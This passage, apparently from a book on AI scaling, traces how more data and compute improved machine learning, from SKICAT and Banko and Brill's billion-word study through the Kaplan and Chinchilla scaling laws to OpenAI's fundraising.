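The main scientific example was a survey of the northern sky made at Palomar Observatory in California. The survey's photographic plates became about 3,000 digital images of 23,040 by 23,040 pixels, a little over 3 terabytes in all, which showed on the order of a billion stars and galaxies. An astronomer who classified one object per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to classify a billion.

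Fayyad had helped build SKICAT, the program that did the job instead. It found each object in the images, measured features such as its brightness, and used decision trees to tell stars from galaxies. A decision tree is a series of tests, each on one feature, that ends in an answer. SKICAT built its trees from examples that astronomers had labelled. For the faintest objects, the astronomers took the labels from a small number of sharper images of the same sky, and SKICAT learned to predict them from the blurrier plates. It classified objects too faint to judge by eye on the plates, with over 90 percent accuracy, and so tripled the number of classified objects compared with earlier photographic surveys.

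### What the argument leaves open

SKICAT shows that a program can outperform people on a task too big for them. A large neural network is only one way to automate analysis, though, and in 1996 it was not the obvious choice. Fayyad and colleagues defined their goal as finding "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data", and they noted that neural networks, though powerful, are harder to understand than decision trees. For example, they plotted 23 bank loans by the borrower's income and debt. A neural network can draw a curved line between the good loans and the bad ones, which may be more accurate than a single cut-off on income, but a bank can state the cut-off as a rule and check whether it makes sense. By contrast, reading GPT-3's parameters at one per second would take a person about 5,500 years, and a single parameter means almost nothing by itself.

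SKICAT also relied on human knowledge that later networks did without. Even a small image of 50 by 50 pixels contains 2,500 numbers, and a program needs a great many examples to learn from so many numbers at once. The astronomers therefore chose which features SKICAT would measure, and the program learned only how to combine them. They left that part to the program because they could not write down a reliable rule for recognising a galaxy.

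Analyzing a large database may not require a large model, or even a program that reads all of it. A random sample of a million records gives the share with a common property to within about a tenth of a percentage point, whether the database holds ten million records or ten billion. Sampling works poorly for rare things. SKICAT's builders expected more than 100,000 quasars among two billion starlike objects, so a sample of a million would contain only about 50. Automated searches also find patterns that are not there. A program that checks all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 fields for a link, using a test that random data passes one time in a thousand, will report about 500 links even if none exist. The usual remedy is a much stricter test, but at a 1993 workshop on the subject one participant estimated that only about half of the work presented had dealt with the problem adequately.

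### A billion words

Analyzing only a sample of the data sacrifices more when a program would keep improving with more examples. In 2001 Banko and Brill measured this improvement in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, using the billion words they had collected at Microsoft Research. They wanted a better grammar checker and had considered inventing new learning methods or giving the programs more detailed descriptions of each sentence. Both would be expensive, so they first tried training existing programs on much more text.

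The task used ten sets of easily confused words, such as then/than, among/between and weather/whether. Banko and Brill replaced every such word in a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* with a marker, and a program had to choose the right word from the context. None of the training text came from that newspaper. They compared four learning programs:

- Naive Bayes counts how often each nearby word occurs with each candidate, and combines these counts into a probability.
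- The perceptron gives each nearby word a weight, adds up the weights and adjusts them after every mistake. It works like a single unit of a neural network.
- Winnow also adds up weights, but corrects them by multiplying instead of adding.
- The memory-based program looks only at the word before and the word after, and picks the candidate that it has most often seen between them.

All four kept improving up to a billion words. Their average accuracy over the ten sets rose by roughly the same amount each time the training text grew tenfold.

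Charts drawn on an ordinary scale had probably misled people before, because a logarithmic curve always seems to level off on them. On such a curve, going from 900,000 to a million words adds less than a sixth of what going from 100,000 to 200,000 adds. In a companion paper from the same year, Banko and Brill trained winnow on portions of the Brown Corpus up to its full million words, and the result seemed to level off when plotted on an ordinary scale. Results in earlier studies of programs that analyse grammar had also seemed to level off at about a million words.

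More data also changed which method was best. The memory-based program was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion. The worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. Many papers at the time reported that a new method made slight gains over older ones on a standard collection of a million words or less, and Banko and Brill saw no reason to expect such rankings to hold with more text. Combining the programs' answers, a popular way to improve accuracy, helped when they were trained on very little text, but it helped little beyond a million words and lowered accuracy with the largest amounts.

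### When the program supplies its own labels

Most language tasks, unlike the choice between confused words, require people to mark the right answers, so Banko and Brill also tested a method that needs less hand-marked text. They trained ten naive Bayes programs on slightly different random selections from a million words with correct answers. The programs then voted on the rest of the text, and wherever all ten agreed, Banko and Brill added the example to the training set with that answer. On four common pairs of words, unanimous votes were right 87 percent of the time, but when the programs split five to five, the answer was right only half the time.

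| Training text | Accuracy on then/than | Accuracy on among/between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct answers | 0.9624 | 0.8183 |
| plus 5 million words, answers from the vote | 0.9588 | 0.8313 |
| plus 10 million, answers from the vote | 0.9620 | 0.8335 |
| plus 100 million, answers from the vote | 0.9715 | 0.8270 |
| plus 500 million, answers from the vote | 0.9588 | 0.8248 |
| 1 billion words, correct answers | 0.9878 | 0.9021 |

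Training on a thousand times more text with correct answers cut errors on then/than by about two-thirds and on among/between by almost half. Adding text labeled by the programs' votes helped at first but then reduced accuracy. On then/than, the program did slightly worse with 500 million extra words than with none. Banko and Brill attributed this to how the examples were selected, since the words on which ten similar programs agree are not a representative sample of the language. Results were much worse when they accepted every voted answer instead of only the unanimous ones, with accuracy on among/between falling to 0.5321 after 500 million words, barely better than chance.

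People could also label fewer words and choose them better. Banko and Brill spent half of the labelling on the cases where the ten programs disagreed most and half on random cases. This gave better accuracy than labelling the same number of random cases, and it worked better when there was more text to choose from. They estimated that marking the parts of speech in a billion words would cost $15 million if people checked every word, about $2 million if they checked only the mistakes, and about $200,000 if each correction also fixed ten mistakes at once. These figures were mostly a goal, because nobody had a way to find all the mistakes without also checking correct words.

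### Data and the size of the model

Banko and Brill also found that winnow and the memory-based program stored steadily more after training as the amount of text grew, across the whole range. They warned that a billion words might be impractical where storage was scarce, unless somebody found a way to compress what the program had learned.

A program that counts word combinations grows with its data, because it adds an entry for each new combination. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, which its builders choose before training. If they give it a hundred times more data without making it larger, at some point it can no longer use the extra examples. To benefit from more data, they therefore have to enlarge the network. The computation needed for training then rises with both the number of parameters and the number of examples.

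More data would not fix all of the remaining errors. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after a billion words. In 57 percent of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that had not appeared in training, as in "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site", so a larger collection might have helped. In 42 percent, the nearby words were not enough to settle the question. The program got "It's like you're king of the hill" wrong because nothing in the few words it used showed whether "you're" or "your" was right. To fix such errors, a program would need a better way of using the whole sentence.

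### The reply from Edinburgh

Banko and Brill concluded that the field should put more effort into larger training collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. In *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), Curran and Osborne tested this advice on one of the simplest quantities in language processing, word frequency. They collected 1.145 billion words of newspaper and newswire text. After every 5 million words, they estimated the frequency of selected words from the text so far and compared each estimate with the word's frequency in the whole collection.

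Estimates for the most common words settled quickly, with "the" and "of" within about 10 percent of their final values after the first 5 million words. Many ordinary but less frequent words, such as "speculation", had early estimates that were too low by up to half and needed about 800 million words to come within 10 percent. Estimates for many other commonplace words never settled. "Tightness", for example, appeared 2,652 times, but it was very rare for a long stretch and then suddenly became frequent.

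Half the collection would have been enough to estimate the frequency of "tightness" to within a few percent if its uses were independent, but words come in bursts. A newspaper that mentions cricket once is likely to mention it again in the same article and for the rest of the tournament. The usual statistical guarantee that an average gets closer to the truth as the sample grows assumes independent draws from an unchanging source, and news text does not meet this condition. Curran and Osborne concluded that people who use very large collections should spend more time on better models, not less, and that these models should take more of the surrounding text into account.

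Curran and Osborne's test does not undermine most of Banko and Brill's result. The test kept the articles in their original order, as someone building a collection would, so part of the drift in word frequency comes from changes in the news and from joining three collections end to end. Banko and Brill had deliberately mixed their sources. The test also measured the frequency of single words, which is not the information a grammar checker needs. Curran and Osborne accepted that more text improves many systems, and Curran had found the same gains in a program that compiled a thesaurus automatically.

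Their advice about models also held up well. A modern language model predicts each word from the hundreds or thousands of words before it, so it gives "cricket" a higher probability once the word has already appeared. Such models became practical only with far more training compute, and they needed far more text to train well.

### "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google, made a much broader case for data. Its title came from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had wondered why simple formulas explain so much of physics. Halevy and his colleagues thought language would never have such formulas, since even an incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages and people coin new words every day. They advised researchers to stop looking for elegant theories and to learn the details from data.

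Halevy and colleagues argued that speech recognition and machine translation had become the biggest successes in language processing because millions of training examples already existed. Both tasks are harder than sorting documents by topic, but people translate documents for the European Union and write captions for television every day because somebody needs them. Nobody marks the parts of speech in a newspaper except to train a program. Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to use the data that exists instead of hoping for hand-labelled data. They thought that encoding knowledge by hand would cost too much on a large scale. One project had spent $10,000 a page putting a chemistry textbook into a form that a computer could reason with, and at that rate a trillion web pages would cost $10 quadrillion.

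Google's language models at the time were mainly tables of how often each short sequence of words occurs. Franz and Brants had published such a table with about 1.18 billion different five-word sequences. Halevy and colleagues reported that simple models of this kind, with enough data, always beat more elaborate models with less data. Some tasks also seemed to have a threshold for the amount of data needed. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs gave poor results with thousands of photographs to choose from and good ones with millions. Halevy and colleagues also suggested that for many tasks, a billion or so examples cover nearly everything people care to distinguish, so a program can look up an answer without learning a general rule.

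The article drew criticism at once. The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009), a blog post on the reaction, listed responses with titles such as "Strings are not Meanings" and "Unreasonable Hypocrisy". The first title points to a real difficulty, and Halevy and colleagues had conceded something like it. They wrote that computers had collected and indexed the web, but that working out what the text means was still an unsolved scientific problem. Even their near-term hopes were modest, such as using millions of web tables to work out when "company" and "company name" label the same thing.

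The advice Halevy and colleagues gave in 2009 turned out to be half right. They recommended using unlabelled data, letting models grow with the data, and keeping rare cases, because rare cases together make up a large share of any text. Large language models do all three. But Halevy and colleagues also distrusted abstract representations created by a program, such as clusters of related words, because these are hard to check and tend to lose information. They preferred to rely on the words people already use. A neural network instead turns each word into a list of numbers that nobody chose or named.

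The neural approach won because tables of counts do not generalise. A table that has recorded "the cat slept on the sofa" contains nothing about "the kitten dozed on the couch", since the two share only "the" and "on". With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain at most a trillion of them. A network that gives "cat" and "kitten" similar numbers can apply what it learned from one sentence to the other. A threshold like the one Halevy and colleagues described may exist for photographs of ordinary scenes, but no collection of text is large enough to contain every long sentence.

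### Three hundred million photographs

Neural networks were the standard method for recognising images by 2017. GPUs and networks had become much bigger since AlexNet, but researchers still trained on the same million or so ImageNet photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of training on far more data. They used JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million photographs, to which software had attached 375 million labels in 18,291 categories.

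Software assigned the labels using web pages, the links between them and the behaviour of users, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. It sometimes confused a tortoise with tortoiseshell glasses. The collection was very uneven, with more than two million pictures of flowers but only 131 of train conductors. Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on these photographs, then trained it further on smaller, hand-labelled sets for particular tasks. For comparison, they trained the same network on ImageNet alone.

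The larger collection helped on every task. Accuracy on ImageNet's own test rose from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. On a standard test of finding objects in a picture, scored out of 100, the network's score rose from 34.3 to 36.7, and to 37.4 when its training had started with ImageNet. Sun and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures, and found that the gain followed the same logarithmic pattern that Banko and Brill had seen with words. The number of categories mattered little. With 30 million pictures, a network that learned about 1,000 categories scored 31.2, compared with 31.9 for one that learned all 18,000.

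These are modest gains for about 250 times as many pictures, and each further gain of the same size takes several times as much data as the one before. Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of the data, because they had trained on the full collection only four times instead of the planned ten and had used settings that researchers had worked out for a million pictures. Those four passes took two months on 50 GPUs.

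A network with 50 layers gained 1.87 points on object detection from the larger collection, while one with 152 layers gained about 3. Sun and colleagues used this difference to explain why other researchers had seen the benefit level off when training on 100 million Flickr photographs. Those researchers had used older networks, AlexNet and VGG, which were probably too limited to use so much data. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of such work, reports that experiments with hashtagged Instagram pictures also found logarithmic gains and a limit set by the size of the model. The survey also concluded that human labels remain indispensable. Even the networks trained on hundreds of millions of automatic labels needed hand-labelled pictures to finish their training and to measure how good they were.

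### Predicting the next word

For text, researchers found a task that needs no labels. The program reads the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word, which the passage itself provides. Banko and Brill had already taken answers from the text in this way for ten sets of commonly confused words, and a language model does so for its whole vocabulary. A 20-word sentence gives 19 examples.

The model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss for one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 2.3 if that probability was one in ten and about 0.7 if it was one in two. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 100 words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 100.

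Google had already shown with its count tables that larger models make better use of unlabelled text. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, by the Google researcher Chelba (2017), describes models for voice search trained on 230 billion words of search queries. A table reduced to 15 million word sequences had a perplexity of 190 (lower is better), while one with 12.7 billion sequences, about 850 times as many, had a perplexity of 108 with the same training text. The speech recogniser also made fewer mistakes as perplexity fell.

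Next-word prediction avoids the problem with Banko and Brill's voted labels. Their programs supplied the labels, so the training set filled up with the programs' mistakes and with cases that were already easy for them. In next-word prediction, the labels come from the people who wrote the text. Some of that text is wrong or badly written, but adding more human-written text does not make the model's own errors more common in the training data.

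Predicting the next word also covers much of what researchers had previously labelled by hand. Continuing "The keys to the cabinet" correctly requires grammar, since the verb should be "are" and not "is", and continuing "The capital of France is" requires a fact. A model that keeps reducing its loss has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning, because all of them help it predict the next word. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, learned to predict words in about 7,000 books and then trained on small labelled sets for each task. GPT-2, a year later, learned from eight million web pages and could answer some questions and summarise articles, often badly, without labelled examples for those tasks.

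At Banko and Brill's average of 5.5 seconds per word and $10 an hour, checking a label for each of the roughly 300 billion words and word fragments in GPT-3's training would have taken about 460 million hours and cost $4.6 billion. People still label some data, but much later in training. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions with tens of thousands of examples that paid workers had written or ranked, a tiny amount compared with the text the model had already been trained on.

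Once labels were free, a laboratory that wanted to train on ten times as much text mainly needed ten times as much computing. It was hard to tell in advance whether the larger model would be worth the money, and around 2020 researchers began to fit formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

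## The case for building larger models on the strength of scaling laws

Building a very large network in the early 2010s was a bet, because nobody could estimate in advance how much the extra size would help. Google made a famous one with a network that learned from still frames of 10 million YouTube videos. Researchers had been shrinking their datasets and models to finish training in a practical time, and the resulting networks learned to detect edges and blobs but nothing as complex as a face. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) suspected that the reduced scale was limiting what these networks could learn.

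Google's network had a billion parameters, compared with about 10 million in other large networks of the time. It trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. It learned from unlabelled pictures by rebuilding each one from its own internal description of it. Afterwards, one of its units could tell faces from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats' faces and human bodies. After further training on labelled photographs from ImageNet, the network chose the right category out of 22,000 for 15.8 percent of photographs, a 70 percent improvement on the best earlier result.

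Success with a network of one size could not show how one ten times as large would perform, but other groups took similar risks. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes a network with 15 billion parameters that learned to detect aircraft, buildings and text without labels. Its builders planned to make the next one deeper and wider.

### Error as a power of the data

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu tried to replace such bets with estimates. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that better network designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and that a company has more control over how much data and computation it uses. They wanted to know how much a given amount of either would improve a network's performance.

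They took good existing networks for four kinds of task and trained them on random portions of a large dataset, each portion about twice the size of the last. For each portion they searched for the size of network that did best. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. Once a portion was large enough for the network to do better than guessing, the results followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

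Here m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. In a power law, multiplying the data by a given factor cuts the error by the same percentage whatever the starting point. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the results form a straight line whose steepness is the exponent b. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

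| Task | What the error measures | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs | wrong first guesses | 0.309 | about 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translating German into English | wrong words or word fragments | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | loss | 0.0936 | about 1,600 times |
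| Predicting the next word | loss | 0.0656 | about 39,000 times |

Language models improved most slowly. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used scaling curves to estimate the data and model size needed to reach a target accuracy, and language again needed the most data.

Networks with quite different designs had lines of the same steepness. A better design lowered the whole line, cutting the error by the same percentage at every dataset size. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could save computing time by comparing designs on small datasets and then scaling up the best one. They also found that the best network size grew more slowly than the dataset. For predicting words, ten times the data called for about five times the parameters.

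Hestness and colleagues re-examined Banko and Brill's 2001 results and found that they also seemed to follow a power law. Banko and Brill, like Sun and colleagues, had described steady gains in accuracy for each tenfold increase in data. The two descriptions look similar over a modest range of dataset sizes, but steady gains would eventually push accuracy past 100 percent, while a power law brings the error toward a limit.

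Theorists had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, far steeper than those Baidu measured, and nobody could explain the difference. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists as an open question why the loss of language models follows a power law at all. Planners who extend the power law to larger models therefore rely on the fact that it has held so far, much as chip makers relied on Moore's five data points.

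### Kaplan's formulas

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish did the same for language models in much more detail. They trained transformers, the network design that nearly all large language models share, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and recommended. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text, about 1.4 per English word in this collection.

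They fitted one formula to each of the three quantities a laboratory can increase:

- loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076
- loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / tokens)^0.095
- loss = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / training compute in FLOP)^0.050

Each formula holds when the other quantities are not the bottleneck. The third also assumes that the laboratory divides its compute optimally between a larger model and more text. The large constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning, so planners mainly use the exponents.

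With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. If Moore's law doubled the compute a laboratory could buy on a fixed budget every two years, those 20 doublings would take 40 years.

An 11 percent cut in loss matters more than it sounds, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a loss of 2.3 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Cutting the loss by 11 percent, to 2.05, reduces the perplexity from about 10 to below 8.

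Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a network hardly mattered. When they varied the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters the same, the loss changed by only a few percent. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

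The formulas must eventually fail because nobody can predict text perfectly. A reader who sees "She ordered a cup of" cannot know whether tea or coffee comes next, so even an ideal model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss. The formulas leave it out and would let the loss fall toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their trend lines but accepted that one had to come. If a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible, a tenfold increase in compute that cuts the total by 11 percent would remove almost three-quarters of the reducible part, and another tenfold increase could not achieve the same cut.

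The formulas also contradicted each other at large scale. The most efficient use of compute added so little text as compute grew that the compute formula eventually predicted a lower loss than was possible under the data formula. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of about 1.7, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, used more than a third of that compute.

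### From small runs to GPT-3

A developer can use such a law to decide whether to train a model that it can afford to train only once. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, wrote about this at Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI researchers, Kaplan among them, had founded. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Train a series of small models with the same design on the same kind of text, each with several times the compute of the one before.
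2. Plot their losses against compute on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the compute that the full budget would buy, and read off the expected loss.
4. Check how the small models' scores on useful tasks changed as their loss fell, and decide whether the expected loss is worth the price.
5. Train the large model, and look for a bug if its loss comes out well above the line.

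If each small run uses a tenth as much compute as the next larger one, all the small runs together use about a ninth as much as the large run. Developers can also use the scaling law to estimate the value of a new idea. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of an improvement that lowers the loss as much as making the model 10 percent larger. The developer can then choose whichever is cheaper.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning on a much larger scale with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, they cited Kaplan's evidence that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and reasoned that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples might improve in the same way. To test this, they trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest earlier model of this type had 17 billion parameters. Compute per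 token rises with the number of parameters, so the seven smaller models together took about a seventh of the compute of the largest.

The loss of the GPT-3 models stayed close to the power law, departing from it at most slightly, over two more orders of magnitude of compute than Kaplan's experiments had covered. Scores on most language tasks also rose fairly smoothly with model size. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires having read the whole passage. Other researchers had recently pointed out that doubling a model's size had improved scores on this test by only 1.5 percent, and had concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, 8 points above the previous best, and 86 percent after seeing a few examples in the right format. It did poorly on some other tests, such as judging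 whether one sentence follows from another.

The GPT-3 project also shows why developers want a forecast. A bug in the filtering software left some test questions in the training text, and Brown and colleagues could not afford to train the model again. They estimated the effect instead and found it small for most tests.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion among researchers who found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. Several expected the trend to continue for models much larger than GPT-3.

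### How to divide the compute

Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger, so that a laboratory with ten times the compute would train a model with about five times the parameters on about twice the text.

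Kaplan advised laboratories with plenty of text and limited compute to train a very large model and stop early, at a loss about 10 percent above the level it would eventually have reached. In his fit to the training curves, one part of the loss shrank slowly as the model grew, and another shrank quickly as training went on. After a fairly short training run, the second part was so small that more text gained little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice looks odd, since the exponent for data (0.095) is larger than the one for parameters (0.076). But the data exponent describes a large model that has learned all it can from a limited collection of text, which is not the situation Kaplan's advice addressed.

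Developers followed this advice for two years. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the analysis in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed levels of compute, giving the smaller ones more text. At every level, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.51. Two other methods gave similar exponents, so ten times the compute should go into about three times the parameters and three times the text.

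The disagreement came largely from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Training programs usually lower it towards the end, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues mostly planned every run for the same length and used losses measured partway through, when the learning rate was still high, so short training looked worse than it was. At small compute budgets, this favoured small models trained for a long time. The distortion faded at larger budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

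Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote a formula that includes the irreducible loss:

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the loss of an ideal model. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. When compute is fixed, a larger model shrinks the second term but leaves less compute for text, which raises the third. If α and β are equal, it is best to increase parameters and tokens at the same rate, and the fitted values were nearly equal.

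DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
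| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, on most of the tests they shared, although that model took almost 50 percent more compute to train. Chinchilla also needs less compute to run than Gopher, since it has a quarter as many parameters. By the same rule, the best use of GPT-3's training compute would have been a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

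The comparison is limited because Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two large models that could be compared directly, and they also differed in a few details of training. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, found that the published margins of error for one of the three methods were implausibly narrow, such as 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. But its new fit of the formula agreed with the other two methods, which supports the equal split.

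Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more text than that. The extra training costs more, but a company whose model answers millions of questions a day saves money on each answer because a smaller model costs less to run.

Hoffmann's correction left the case for spending more on compute intact, since the loss still fell as compute rose, but it made the amount of training text more important. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, 70 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

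### Raising the money

OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed enormous amounts of compute well before anyone at the company fitted a scaling law to language models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's reply to a lawsuit by its co-founder Musk, includes internal emails about how that changed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these with other emails that came out in the court case. OpenAI chose the emails in its reply to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company, so they may make the need for money look more obvious than it was. But they date from before anyone knew how the plans would turn out.

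Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, changed his mind about the importance of compute in a little over a year. In February 2016 he wrote to Musk that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing, and that massive clusters of machines were worth having but played "a less important role". In June 2017 he wrote that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Previously, a large cluster could only run many small experiments side by side, which Sutskever thought gave it little advantage, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since found ways to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs, and he estimated that a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to keep up.

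OpenAI's own work also suggested that experiments would need to grow. Its program for playing the video game Dota 2 already used over a thousand processor cores per experiment for a simplified, one-on-one version of the game. Sutskever expected the full five-on-five game to need experiments at least ten times as large.

A longer email in July 2017 gave figures for the plan. OpenAI would grow from 600 GPUs to 5,000 over the next year, for at most $12 million plus $5 to $6 million in running costs. After that, its hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He expected computing for neural networks to get ten times faster each year for four or five years, because new chips would do more operations in parallel, and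 called Moore's law "comparatively leisurely". The same email forecast that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. The email is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed, but much weaker evidence that their beliefs were justified.

By the end of 2018, OpenAI had published a measurement of how much faster than Moore's law the compute used in the largest training runs was growing. That December, Musk, who had left the board, wrote in an email that the company needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

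In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power as well as new algorithms, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Investors' profits were capped. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* reported that the first investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could earn back at most 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit.

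Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called this petty cash compared with what the company would need. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a recording from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, a speaker from OpenAI still gave the cost of data centres as the reason for the structure, and added that AI start-ups spend most of the money they raise on cloud providers. The limit on profits ended when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Such a company has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

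OpenAI reorganised itself and accepted Microsoft's money after the Baidu results but before Kaplan's formulas appeared in January 2020. Its leaders already believed that compute was decisive, mostly because of their experience with games and images. The formulas then gave them a way to choose the size of a language model and predict its loss. They also gave other companies, which had not shared that belief, a reason to pay for models of the same size.

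### Loss and abilities

A scaling law predicts loss, but customers pay for abilities such as translation or programming. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Ganguli and colleagues collected examples of such changes, including three-digit addition in GPT-3 models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added correctly less than 1 percent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8 percent of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. Someone looking only at the smaller models would have had little reason to expect the largest one to do arithmetic.

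Part of this suddenness comes from how people score the task. Suppose a model gets each of three digits right independently, and an answer counts only if all three are right. With 20 percent accuracy per digit, it gets 0.8 percent of the sums right. With 43 percent it gets 8 percent, and with 93 percent it gets 80 percent. Accuracy per digit improves fairly steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer who measured accuracy per digit could have seen progress earlier, but only after thinking to test arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues stressed that people often discover what a large model can do, including harmful things, only after it exists.

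One reply to the objection that scaling laws don't predict performance on particular tasks is that investors selling a general-purpose model need to predict only its average performance. Each task is a tiny part of what a model learns, and performance on it may change abruptly, but the average over many tasks follows the loss fairly reliably, much as the seasons are easier to predict than daily weather. Performance on a particular task can sometimes be forecast too. Ganguli and colleagues asked models of increasing size to guess how people would rate films, and the error shrank smoothly as the models grew. Extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need about 800 trillion parameters, over 4,500 times as many as GPT-3, to match the best specialised software. The forecast was therefore an argument against building a larger model for that purpose.

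The argument from scaling laws supports building a larger model, but it does not help anyone who needs to know which abilities will appear, or when. Even informed people have predicted this badly. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be about 63 percent, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

### Expectations that attract money

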